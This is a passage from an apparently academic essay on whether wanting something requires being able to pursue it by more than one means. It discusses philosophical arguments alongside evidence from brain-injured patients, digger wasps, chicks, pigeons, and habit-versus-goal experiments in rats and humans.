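The first seems true and the second false. But it is supposed to be impossible for Wendy to make herself imagine anything. On the standard theory of such statements, which comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a statement is true if the rest of it holds in the possible situations most like the actual one in which the "if" part is true. When the "if" part is impossible, there are no such situations to make the statement false, so both statements count as true. Döring and Eker reject this part of the theory. They hold that facts about Wendy's present psychology make the first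 statement true and the second false, and that she therefore has a disposition that can never show itself. They also mention that her inability might not be an absolute impossibility, since a change in her neurochemistry might enable her to perform mental acts. The standard theory could then handle her case.

Döring and Eker also argue that a person can't desire something while she is clear that nothing she could do would contribute to it. She can still desire it if she is undecided about whether anything she could do would help. They find some support for this in grammar. English speakers say "I wish that he were here too" but not "I want that he were here too", although Döring and Eker admit that "I want him back!" sounds perfectly natural from someone in grief.

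This second argument supports the flexibility requirement less than it may seem to. Suppose Wendy becomes less sure of herself and starts to wonder whether concentrating on snow might make it snow. She is still incapable of concentrating, but she is now undecided, so the reason for calling her attitude a mere wish no longer applies. Strawson's Weather Watchers fail this condition only because they understand their situation so well, and confused Weather Watchers could meet it while still having no means of doing anything.

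Some philosophers who tie desire to motivation draw the line between desires and wishes elsewhere. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, accepts that people can desire a drop in temperature that they can't bring about, provided they would try if they came to believe that they could. Milligan points to grief, in which a person wants someone back while seeing that nothing can be done. In another of his examples, a man's best friend has written a paper arguing that some strange stuff on a distant planet is H2O. The man doesn't care about the planet, but he wants his friend to be right, and once he understands the theory he wants the stuff to be H2O. He can do nothing about it, and may not even feel frustrated. We could call this a wish, but if we call every want a wish once the person sees that she can't help to bring it about, we make it true by definition that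 desire needs some prospect of acting, and we learn nothing about these people from that claim.

Some people seem to have no means because any action would spoil what they want. Wall's examples are a candidate who wants a committee to choose her without her needing to do anything, and a parent who wants a child to pass her exams on her own. On the action-based theory, these desires look self-defeating. Döring and Eker reply that the candidate is disposed both to refrain from interfering and to act. If she heard that a well-connected uncle was about to telephone the committee on her behalf, she would ask him not to. She therefore has several means to her end and is not a counterexample.

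### What can count as a trigger

Döring and Eker attribute a disposition to Wendy by supposing that she could act. Milligan objects that if we can suppose anything we like, the link between desire and disposition can never fail and is therefore empty. He says that, by that standard, he already has a disposition to create universes, because he would create them if somebody turned him into a suitable god. He proposes two limits on what can trigger a disposition.

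He takes one limit on a disposition's trigger from Strawson, which is that the trigger can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a pile of the chemicals in Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if somebody first organized it into Milligan. He adds a second limit, which is that the trigger can't include new beliefs about what is desirable or about which acts would bring about a desired outcome. Without some such limit, he argues, Gandhi had a disposition to mass murder, since Gandhi would have attempted it if he had come to think it desirable and believed that the conditions were right. Milligan would say that this describes a disposition to form a disposition.

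The limit on creating agents excludes Wendy, who can't perform even mental actions. But she isn't much like the pile of chemicals, because she is already in favor of snow and the supposition only lets her show it. Whoever assembled the chemicals could as easily make a man who booed. The supposition about Gandhi doesn't reveal an attitude he already has, either. He would have attempted almost any act if he had thought it desirable, so this fact about him doesn't distinguish murder from gardening. Milligan seems right about Gandhi but less clearly right about Wendy.

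Milligan's ban on new beliefs about *means* is harder to accept. The visitor at the flooded river would take the hill road only after somebody told him about it. On Milligan's rule he isn't disposed to take it now, so limits in knowledge would threaten the flexibility requirement as much as limits in make-up do. Milligan defends his distinction by its use in ethics. He argues that a person with disreputable dispositions is blameworthy or corrupt, while someone merely disposed to form them is at worst morally weak. But suppose a nephew longs for his aunt's money and would poison her today if he knew which mushrooms in her garden were deadly. He lacks only a belief about means, and most people would say he is already dangerous.

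Federico Lauria, who edited the collection with Deonna, describes someone with a deeper limit. His Romeo is so depressed that he has lost every disposition to act. He still strongly wants Juliet to fare well, has no conflicting desire, and believes that he could do something for her. Lauria stresses that the depression has damaged Romeo's motivational system, not just masked a disposition he still has. This would be a human case of a limit in make-up, and if Romeo does want Juliet to fare well, the flexibility requirement is false. Pineda-Oliva highly doubts that such a case is even conceivable, but he doesn't say what is incoherent about it. Lauria also needs a way to tell a damaged disposition from a masked one, since either description would fit if Romeo recovered and immediately wrote to Juliet.

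### Patients who follow commands without moving

Some patients with severe brain injuries come close to the Weather Watchers' condition. Doctors diagnose a vegetative state when a patient is awake but shows no sign of awareness. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* recounts how, in 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues tested a 23-year-old woman who was still in this state five months after her injury. They asked her to imagine playing tennis at some times and walking through her home at others, while a functional MRI scanner recorded changes in blood flow in her brain. According to *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness*, activity rose in the supplementary motor area when she heard "tennis" and in a different set of regions, including the parahippocampal gyrus, when she heard "house". Her results were indistinguishable from those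 of healthy volunteers. In a follow-up study, 4 of 23 vegetative patients responded consistently to such commands.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data from six centers on 353 adults. Staff examined each patient at the bedside, and the patients also did tasks such as imagining playing tennis or opening and closing a hand during functional MRI or EEG (which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp).

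| Response to commands at the bedside | Patients | Followed commands on MRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| None observed | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Observed | 112 | 43 (38%) |

The lower row counts sixty-nine patients who had followed commands or spoken intelligibly at the bedside but showed no response on MRI or EEG. The tasks require minutes of sustained effort, and the researchers designed their analysis to avoid false positives even if it missed some patients. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands. The figure of 25 per cent is also uncertain, because the patients were not a random sample, the centers used different methods, and the rate at individual centers ranged from 2 to 45 per cent. Just over half of the sixty also showed some other sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes, so they could still show some behavior,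 unlike a Weather Watcher.

According to *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage*, one objection to the 2006 result is that the woman's brain may have responded to the spoken instructions automatically, without any decision on her part. Later work makes this less plausible, at least for some patients. *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies* describes a patient who answered simple questions in the scanner using mental imagery. If imagining tennis means yes and imagining the house means no, a question about the patient's family contains neither word, so an automatic reaction to the word "tennis" wouldn't produce the right answer. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) asked a patient with a 12-year diagnosis of vegetative state to try to move each hand, and found EEG evidence of attempted movements. That patient was trying to move,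 which is enough to meet the flexibility requirement, since it requires only that a creature would try.

These researchers were looking for awareness, not desire, but a patient who keeps imagining tennis for minutes because somebody asked her to presumably wants to do what they asked. Her obstacle is bodily, and if she could speak, she would very likely make requests of her own. Supposing that she could speak doesn't break the rule against turning things into agents, because Milligan regards a paralyzed person as an incapacitated agent and this patient already performs mental acts, so she meets the counterfactual version of the requirement.

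Whether she has any means *now* depends on whether mental acts can be means. Strawson objects to theories that tie desire to overt, public behavior, and if only such behavior counts as action, she has no means. But imagining something is an action on any ordinary view, and it can sometimes get her what she wants. Imagining tennis won't bring a nurse when she is in bed on the ward, but it may bring her a painkiller in the scanner if somebody has asked whether she is in pain and has agreed to read tennis as yes. She then has a means she lacked on the ward, though nothing about her has changed, and it would be odd to say that she began to want relief when the scan started. Other mental acts, such as counting to stay awake or picturing a beach to calm down, work without a scanner, though they serve ends within her own mind.

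A patient who still felt thirst but could no longer begin even a mental act would be a real Weather Watcher. None of these tests could identify her, because they all require the patient to do something.

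## Animals that cannot change how they approach food

If an animal wanted food but its nervous system could produce only one routine for getting it, the flexibility requirement would be false. Philosophers have often looked for rigid routines among insects, usually citing a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. Experiments on chicks and pigeons are less famous but test rigidity more directly.

### The wasp that inspects her nest

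A female digger wasp paralyzes a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect the burrow. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in as food for her larvae. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In a popular 1963 book, the engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote that the wasp never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in, and that one wasp repeated the routine forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mindless behavior, and Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years.

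In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the story to its origins and found that the wasps' behavior was less uniform than the story suggests. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also tested a second colony of the same species, whose wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after a few trials. Around 1900, George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American *Sphex* on three days, and each time she stopped the extra inspections after seven repetitions at most. A book on Wooldridge's reading list described Fabre's result and the Peckhams' in the same paragraph, but Wooldridge retold only Fabre's. A later philosopher wrote that an experimenter could catch out "all Sphex wasps" in this way.

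Jane Brockmann's 1985 test is the most systematic one Keijzer describes. She moved the prey up to fifteen times for each of 31 wasps. Twelve went back inside the burrow every time, ten stopped repeating the visit and pulled the prey in, five gave up searching, and four did not finish for other reasons. When Brockmann finally put the prey where the wasp had left it, the wasp always pulled it in, so even the most repetitive wasps succeeded. The visit may also be useful, since Walter Teschner noticed that some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. To skip the visit, such a wasp would have to learn to turn round somewhere else.

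Breaking the loop doesn't show that a wasp wants to feed her larvae, though. She might stop inspecting the hole merely because she has done it so often, as people stop hearing a clock that ticks all day. One of Teschner's wasps, nesting on a steep slope, is more suggestive. Six times she brought her caterpillar up to the hole but couldn't turn and grab it fast enough. The seventh time she held it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned. That looks like a new way to reach the same goal, but it was one wasp on one occasion. The digger wasp is a poor counterexample to the flexibility requirement, because many of the wasps are not very rigid and nobody has shown that the rigid ones want anything.

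### Chicks and a retreating cup

A hungry chick's desire for food is harder to doubt. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put forty young chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a food cup they already knew. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the direction the chick walked. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for twenty of them and half as far for the other twenty, which were controls.

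Suppose a chick starts at distance *d* from the cup and walks a distance *x* toward it. The new distance is:

- *d* − *x* + 2*x* = *d* + *x*, if the cup moves twice as far
- *d* − *x* + *x*/2 = *d* − *x*/2, if the cup moves half as far

If a chick in the double-speed group starts 8 cm from the food cup and steps 1 cm toward it, the cup moves 2 cm away and the gap grows to 9 cm. If the chick instead steps 1 cm away, the cup follows by 2 cm and the gap shrinks to 7 cm. The chick can therefore reach the food only by walking 8 cm away from it. A control chick at the same distance must walk 16 cm toward the cup, which is farther but in the usual direction.

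Only the cup moved for half of each group, while for the other half the cup was fixed inside a long, floorless box that moved as a whole, so everything the chick could see moved with the cup. The chicks had gone eleven hours without food. Each had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute per trial to reach the cup. A chick started 7.6 cm from the cup, and the distance increased, up to 53 cm, each time it succeeded on four trials in a row.

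| What moved | Success when it moved twice as far as the chick | Success when it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |
| Everything in view | 22% | 94% |

On the last day Hershberger switched the motor off and gave every chick ten more trials. All four groups now reached the cup at least 96 per cent of the time, so the earlier failures didn't come from weakness or lack of appetite.

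When only the cup moved, every double-speed chick first got better and then got worse over the ten days, a change that the averages don't show. A piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the spot where chick and cup would meet. The chicks learned to walk to the tape, stop, turn round and eat, and all but one at some point managed this four times in a row from the farthest start. Then they began to turn too soon. Once a chick was facing the cup, it ran at it and drove it away, and soon it was running back and forth along the alley. Some chicks strolled away from the cup, pecking at the wall, then suddenly turned and lunged at it. Hershberger thinks that the tape and the cup attracted the chicks in opposite directions. The cup probably became more tempting as the chicks neared the tape because they were also getting closer to the food, whereas an animal making an ordinary detour round a fence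 gets farther from the food as it nears the end of the fence.

When everything in view moved, half of the double-speed chicks never succeeded four times in a row, even from 7.6 cm. But Chick No. 3 failed only six of his last sixty trials. He faced the side wall with his head up and sidestepped along the alley until the glitter tape was straight in front of him, then lowered his head and ate. If he stopped in the wrong place and looked down, he chased the cup like the others but soon gave up and went back to sidestepping.

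Hershberger concludes that a chick selects what to approach and its legs automatically make whatever corrections normally cause that object to loom larger. This is persistence in Nagel's sense, but in the double-speed runway every correction made the error worse. Something similar happens to a driver who is reversing a trailer for the first time. He sees the trailer drift to the right and steers left, as he would in a car, which pushes it farther to the right. He still wants to park it, and he can also ask a friend to do it, or unhitch the trailer and push it. The chick, too, may still want the food after failing with one movement, but whether it meets the flexibility requirement depends on whether it could have done anything else.

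The five worst chicks averaged less than one success a day, so they may have failed because they had little chance to learn that walking away works. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the chicks that walked to the tape for days and then stopped. These chicks had been able to walk away from food, but they seem to have been unable to keep doing it with the cup in view.

### Pigeons that lose food by pecking

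The double-speed runway resembles an omission schedule, in which responding cancels the reward that would otherwise come. Psychologists have studied these schedules mostly with pigeons. If an experimenter lights a small disc on the wall, called a key, shortly before delivering grain, pigeons start to peck the key even though they would get the grain anyway. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* recounts that Brown and Jenkins found 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key at least once in 160 trials.

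In 1969 David and Harriet Williams changed an experiment so that if a pigeon pecked the lit key, the light went off and no grain came. A pigeon that never pecked would get every meal. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) report in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* that most of the pigeons kept pecking, though less than before, and lost a good deal of food. Only one collected more than 90 per cent of the available grain.

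In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave the same pigeons two kinds of trial. Pecking cancelled the food on red-key trials and had no effect on it on white-key trials. The experimenters matched how often food came on the two kinds of trial. The pigeons were sensitive to the difference in what pecking did, but they still pecked the red key.

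Williams and Williams also added a second key that lit up at the same time and had no effect when pecked. The pigeons moved most of their pecks to this harmless key, and when the experimenters swapped the two keys' roles without warning, the birds soon switched. Lesaint and colleagues show that a simpler process than choosing a better means could produce this behavior. In their computer model, one learning system works out the consequences of actions, and another only attaches value to objects that come before food. Food follows whenever the bird pecks the harmless key but not when it pecks the other, so the harmless key becomes more attractive. The value-attaching system can therefore redirect the pecks without learning what pecking does.

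The same model offers an explanation for conflicting results. In a later study by Sanabria and colleagues, pigeons on a similar schedule largely stopped pecking. Lesaint and colleagues reproduce both results by giving the value-attaching system a large weight in some simulated birds and a small weight in others. They set the weights by hand to fit the results, so the model shows only that differences between birds could explain the conflict. The procedures also differed, since a peck didn't turn off the light in the later study. Either way, not every pigeon keeps pecking under every omission schedule.

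Pigeons might peck at the key because pecking has got them food all their lives. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, tested this by raising chicks that had never approached food. From the third day after hatching, they put wet mash into the chicks' beaks by hand, in the dark. In the test box they lit a key for six seconds, then lifted the chick out and put dry mash in its beak. If the chick touched the key, it got no food on that trial.

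All four chicks in the food group started touching the key after 11 to 21 pairings of light and food. By the fifth session they touched it 20 to 90 per cent of the times it lit up. Another four chicks got water instead of food, and four more got sand. The food chicks pecked at the key quickly with open beaks, while the water chicks stretched their necks slowly and made scooping movements, which is how chicks drink. Of 140 touches on the key that signaled food, 137 were pecks, and of 147 on the key that signaled water, 142 were drinking movements. The sand chicks never approached the key that signaled sand.

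The groups were very small, and the person who fed the chicks also classified their movements. The water chicks had become so weak that the researchers let them peck at dry food before the chicks began to respond to the key. Pecking at food is unlikely to explain why they then made drinking movements at the key. The experiment makes it likely that chicks hatch with one set of movements for food and another for water, and only have to learn which sights to direct them at.

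### Two tests for an intentional act

Psychologists call an act intentional when the animal does it because it wants something and believes the act will bring it about. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a standard they proposed five years earlier, under which an act must pass two tests before they will explain it by a belief and a desire. To test for the belief, an experimenter changes whether the act causes the outcome and sees whether the animal adjusts. To test for the desire, the experimenter changes how much the outcome is worth to the animal and again sees whether the animal adjusts.

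A chick that keeps chasing the cup even though chasing drives the cup away seems to fail the belief test. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks reached the food on about 30 per cent of trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching the cup works. People keep many beliefs that are borne out less often than that. For example, an angler who catches something on one trip in three still thinks that fishing is a way to get fish.

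Heyes and Dickinson reply with the record of one pigeon over 40 trials on an omission schedule. At first it pecked the lit key on every trial, so no food came. The light then stopped signaling food, and the pecking died away. Because the bird wasn't pecking, food began to follow the light again, and this brought the pecking back. The record contains two full cycles, and Heyes and Dickinson say that the pattern often goes on indefinitely. The meals that restarted the pecking arrived without a peck. If occasional success had been sustaining a belief that pecking produces food, those meals should have weakened it.

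This is a good reply about the pigeon, but Allen and Bekoff's objection has more force for the chicks. A chick in the cup-alone group that had walked to the tape turned to the cup just before eating, so it could easily have credited the turn and not the walk. Hershberger also mentions that a chick sometimes snatched a beakful as the cup receded, so chasing occasionally got it food. And in its home cage, where it ate every day, the food cup stayed still. A chick with this experience might well believe that going toward food is the way to get it. On the other hand, the chicks' improvement and later decline looks a little like the pigeon's cycle, since both the chicks and the pigeon went back to approaching after a run of success at staying away.

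Allen and Bekoff also objected that a desire can cause behavior that makes no sense as a means to its object. This happens in people, as when a passenger who sees the car getting too close to a truck stamps on the floor where the brake would be. His foot moves because he wants the car to stop, but he doesn't believe that stamping will help. Heyes and Dickinson accept that such cases are possible and ask how anyone could tell them apart from behavior with no desire behind it. We can tell with the passenger because he also shouts "Brake!", and an animal would likewise need some second way to show what it wants.

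### Three readings of the chase

A defender of the flexibility requirement could say that the chick doesn't want the food and only reacts to the sight of the cup by running at it, much as iron filings move toward a magnet. But the chick uses the same legs and makes the same corrections to reach its food when the cup stays still, so if the chase involves no wanting, an ordinary walk to the food cup probably doesn't either. The defender would also have to say, implausibly, that a young chick that has gone all night without eating, and runs at its food so fast that it slips and falls, has no desire for it.

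Another possibility is that the chick wants food but that desire doesn't cause the chase. This reading is compatible with Heyes and Dickinson's tests, which apply to particular acts, so an animal can fail them with one movement and pass with another. On this reading, the chase is not evidence about whether wanting something requires more than one way to pursue it.

Alternatively, the chick may want the food but have only one built-in way to get it, like the creature in Peacocke's objection to Bennett that has only one way of catching flies. Hershberger's account is similar, since he thinks the chick chooses its goal but not its movements. The results from newly hatched chicks give this view a little support, because they show that an unlearned movement can suit what the animal is about to get. They don't show that a want produces the movement, because a mechanism that simply linked the taste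 of food to pecking and the taste of water to scooping would give the same results.

Changing the value of the food, a method called outcome devaluation, could help separate these readings. Lesaint and colleagues suggest it for a related puzzle about rats. An experimenter could teach chicks that a red cup holds mash and a blue cup holds seed. In another box, the chicks would learn to step on one pedal for mash and another for seed. The experimenter would then let them eat mash until they tired of it, and watch what they did with the cups and pedals when neither provided food. The test should compare their responses for mash with those for seed, because a full chick might be slower at everything.

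| Reading | Chasing the mash cup | Stepping on the mash pedal |
|---|---|---|
| The chick doesn't want food | No special drop | No special drop |
| It wants food, but the chase doesn't come from the want | No special drop | Drops |
| It wants food, and the chase is its built-in route | Drops | Drops, if it can learn the pedal at all |

A negative result would need careful interpretation. Heyes and Dickinson point out that rats trained while hungry to work for sugar solution don't change their behavior when they become thirsty, unless they have previously had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who left out that experience would wrongly conclude that the rats' work had nothing to do with what they wanted. The chicks would also need a chance to taste mash after eating their fill of it.

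A drop in chasing wouldn't prove that the chick uses the chase as a means, either. The passenger stops stamping once he no longer cares whether the car stops, even though he never thought stamping worked. This matters less for the flexibility requirement than it might seem, because a desire produces the movement in both cases.

The pedal matters more because a chick that learns to use it has a second way of getting food and is ready to take it. That chick meets the requirement even if its approach to a visible cup is completely fixed. Refuting the requirement would take a chick that could learn no other way to get the food but whose chasing still changed with the food's value. Chick No. 3 got his food by sidestepping with his eyes on the wall, which makes it doubtful that chicks are so limited.

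## How experiments tell habits from goal-directed acts

A hungry rat that presses a lever for a food pellet may be pressing to get the food, or only because pressing in that box has been rewarded before, much as people reach for the light switch during a power cut. Outcome devaluation, which makes the food worthless to the rat, can distinguish these cases. Psychologists treat it as the standard test of whether an act is a habit, so whether habits count against the flexibility requirement depends partly on what this test measures.

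### Making the food worthless

Adams and Dickinson introduced the test in 1981. Rats first learn to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then takes them away from the lever and makes the pellets worthless to half of them, either by making those rats sick after they eat pellets or by letting them eat pellets until they want no more. All the rats then go back to the lever, and the experimenter counts how often they press it. Pressing produces no pellets during this test.

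A rat should press less from the start of the test if it remembers that pressing produces pellets and it no longer wants them. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that the rat needs both this knowledge and the ability to judge a pellet's current value to it. These correspond roughly to the belief and the desire that Heyes and Dickinson test for separately. De Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* that theories built on this kind of learning can also capture how people act on their beliefs and desires.

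The experimenter withholds food during the test because a rat that got a pellet might find it disgusting and press less afterward. The rat could learn this from the bad experience alone, even if it hadn't known what the lever produced. Without pellets, the loss of value can affect the rat's pressing only through what the rat remembers.

In 1982 Adams reported that the result depends on how long the rats have trained. After illness had put them off pellets, rats that had earned 100 pellets at the lever pressed less than rats that still liked pellets, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much. Researchers usually conclude that long training had turned lever pressing into a habit.

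### Two ways to put a value on a press

Researchers who model learning mathematically describe the contrast as two ways of calculating what a press is worth. A goal-directed animal multiplies the chance of the outcome by the outcome's present worth:

value of pressing = chance of a pellet × present worth of a pellet

Suppose a rat's lever press has a 0.9 chance of producing a pellet, and a pellet is worth 1. Pressing is then worth 0.9. If the pellet's worth falls to 0, the value of pressing becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0, even before the rat touches the lever again.

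A habitual animal uses a stored value, *Q*, which changes only when the animal presses and something happens or fails to happen:

*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*)

Here *r* is the reward that followed the latest press, and the learning rate *α* is the fraction of the gap between *r* and *Q* that the animal closes each time. If nine presses in ten bring a pellet worth 1, *Q* settles near 0.9. But *Q* contains no record of what the reward was, so it stays near 0.9 when the rat gets sick from pellets in another cage. Theories in which the lever simply triggers the press, with no stored value, make the same prediction.

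During the test, *r* is always 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first press changes *Q* to 0.9 + 0.1(0 − 0.9) = 0.81, and each further press lowers *Q* by a tenth of its current value. The table compares rats whose pellets are now worthless with rats whose pellets are still good, assuming that a goal-directed rat lowers its estimate of the *chance* of a pellet at the same rate.

| Unrewarded presses so far | Habitual, pellets worthless | Habitual, pellets good | Goal-directed, pellets worthless | Goal-directed, pellets good |
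|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

Habitual rats therefore also press less as the test goes on, as do rats that still like pellets, so a decline during the test is not evidence that a rat is goal-directed. The evidence is the difference in pressing between rats that still like pellets and rats that no longer do. That difference should be zero if the press is a habit. If the rats are goal-directed, it is largest at the start, which is a good reason to keep the test short.

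By the same arithmetic, if the experimenter delivered food, habitual rats that received worthless pellets would drop to 0.53 after five presses, while those that received good ones would stay at about 0.9. The groups would differ even though no rat had considered what a pellet was worth before pressing, so the difference would not show that the pressing was goal-directed.

These formulas don't explain why 500 pellets should have a different effect from 100. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value is within 0.0001 of its final level after 100 presses, so the next 400 hardly change it. Something else must determine which calculation controls the rat's behavior. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, propose that it is time, because working out what an act will lead to takes longer than looking up a stored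 value. Early in training the stored value is unreliable, so the slower calculation is worth the delay, but after long training the slower calculation would rarely change what the animal does. They simulated an animal that presses a lever and then goes to the food tray, and changed the food's worth from 1 to −1, as if someone had poisoned it. The simulated animal responded to the change after moderate training but not after extensive training.

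### Long training does not always produce habits

Results in rats vary more than this account suggests. *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Colwill and Rescorla, 1985) reports the opposite of Adams's finding. But habits can form very quickly. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes 13 rats for which every trial began with the lever sliding into the box. Their lever pressing was sensitive to the outcome's loss of value after one training session but not after six.

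Rats also form habits sooner when the lever delivers food only after some time has passed than when it delivers food after a certain number of presses. When the number of presses counts, pressing faster earns more food, which may help keep the connection between pressing and food in the rat's mind.

De Wit and colleagues also note that experimenters who produced habits in rats gave them a single response to make for a single kind of food. Dickinson has suggested that this might matter because an animal that presses steadily, with nothing else to do, stops finding out what happens when it doesn't press, and so loses track of what its pressing achieves. Having only one means available hides an animal's flexibility from an observer and, if Dickinson is right, may also gradually make the animal less responsive to what it is working for.

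Failure to respond to a change in value isn't always a sign of habit. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Before the test, each rat spent an hour eating either the food it had worked for or ordinary lab chow, so that all the rats were full but only some were tired of the food that the lever produced. Only the rats trained for eight days responded to the difference. The 16-day rats fit Adams's pattern, but two days is very little time to form a habit by repetition. The two-day rats may not yet have learned what the lever produced.

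### Attempts to give people habits

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported that long training affects people as it affects rats. Their volunteers pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack and then ate one kind until they no longer enjoyed it. Afterwards the 16 people who had practiced for one day pressed less for that snack, while the 15 who had practiced for three days kept pressing.

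De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by long practice and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to prevent unpleasant shocks to their wrists. Some practiced twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the student that no more shocks would come there. On average, the students reduced their pressing by 74 per cent for the safe wrist and by 2 per cent for the other, and longer practice made no reliable difference. A version with loud noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal also failed to produce habits. In another experiment, 43 people learned which key earned which coin. The experimenters then announced a stock market crash that made some of the coins count against them. People held back just as well with signals they had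 seen 160 times as with those they had seen 32 times.

The other two experiments repeated Tricomi's in New York and Amsterdam. In New York, the one-day group averaged about 1,900 presses during practice, and the three-day group about 8,600. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on and more for the other one.

Three days may be too short to form a habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) points out that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, usually in familiar places and with practice spread over time. It reports a new task that does produce habits in people.

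Four laboratories then repeated the snack experiment with 306 people. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) report in *Determining the effects of training duration* that longer training had no reliable effect on average in any of the five samples. Across the samples, 94 people clearly pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while the other 212 changed little or not at all. This larger group included 68 per cent of the people trained for one day and 71 per cent of those trained for three. Pool and colleagues suggest that the task produces habits so fast that a single day is enough for most people, so further training would add little.

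*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full of M&Ms may be glad to win more to eat later, and the experiment didn't require her to eat them right away. If so, she is pursuing a goal, but the experimenter has misidentified it.

To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. A group of 107 students pressed keys to earn gold bars and diamonds, which were worth the same, until they saw a message that gold would now reduce their winnings. This time 71 adjusted strongly, and most of the other 36 adjusted to some extent. More students adjusted strongly after three days of practice (40 of 52) than after one day (31 of 55). Students who rated the two rewards more alike after the message also changed their pressing less. Vázquez-Millán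 and colleagues found a similar relationship when they reanalyzed the data from Pool's laboratories.

These results make it hard to believe that one day of this task gives most people a habit, but they don't rule out habits altogether. The correlations between ratings and pressing were weak, at 0.32 in the money experiment and 0.20 in Pool's data, so failed devaluation probably doesn't account for everyone who kept pressing. Losing money is also a stronger reason to stop than being tired of M&Ms, so the students may have had a habit that they made an effort to override.

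Stress might explain some of the variation between people. Among the 199 volunteers in Pool's study who completed questionnaires, those with little anxiety and worry did become less responsive to value with longer training, while those with more were unresponsive from the start. Pool and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found no such pattern in their students.

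### Habits that appear when people have to hurry

If people can override their habits, an experimenter might detect those habits by giving people no time to override them. Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, taught 22 volunteers which of four keys to press for each of four Phoenician letters. After 4,000 trials over four days, the experimenters swapped the keys for two of the letters. Without time pressure, the volunteers needed about 44 trials to learn the new arrangement. This was hardly more than the 40 they needed with another set of letters that they had barely practiced, so by this measure they had no habit to overcome.

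The volunteers then had to press a key exactly on the last of four tones. The experimenters controlled how long people had to prepare by showing the letter at any point in the 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds, the volunteers could only guess. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds they often pressed the old key, and with more time they usually pressed the new one. They didn't show this tendency to press the old key for letters they had barely practiced.

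Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a model in which the letter makes a person prepare the old response but not necessarily carry it out. Suppose the old response is ready after 0.35 seconds and the correct one replaces it after 0.5. Someone who has to move at 0.4 seconds presses the old key, but someone who can wait until 0.7 presses the right one. More practice makes the old response ready sooner, which lengthens the period in which a person who has to move will press the old key. If she always has an extra fifth of a second, she can therefore have a habit for years without anyone noticing.

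Several laboratories have replicated the finding about time pressure. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) also reports that longer training made people slip into old responses more often in a maze game. The effect was weaker when people no longer had to keep track of which of two plans applied, so mental load may act much like time pressure. People often combine habit with deliberate choice, as when a driver follows her usual route while looking out for a new shop. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), Wagner, Frölich and colleagues studied this mix by giving 60 people a task in which a practiced sequence of actions sometimes matched their goal and sometimes conflicted with it.

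Hardwick and colleagues changed which key was correct, so their experiment is closer to a test of changed means than of changed value. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, compared the two kinds of change after identical training. Volunteers played a character called Sam, who contacted four organizations by phone or bicycle and in return got to meet people or spend time in nature. After six sessions and 1,440 trials, 29 volunteers learned that Sam was now bored with one of these rewards and should ignore the organizations that provided it. Another 28 learned that two organizations had changed how they wanted Sam to contact them. Everyone had to respond when a tone sounded, between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds after the organization appeared.

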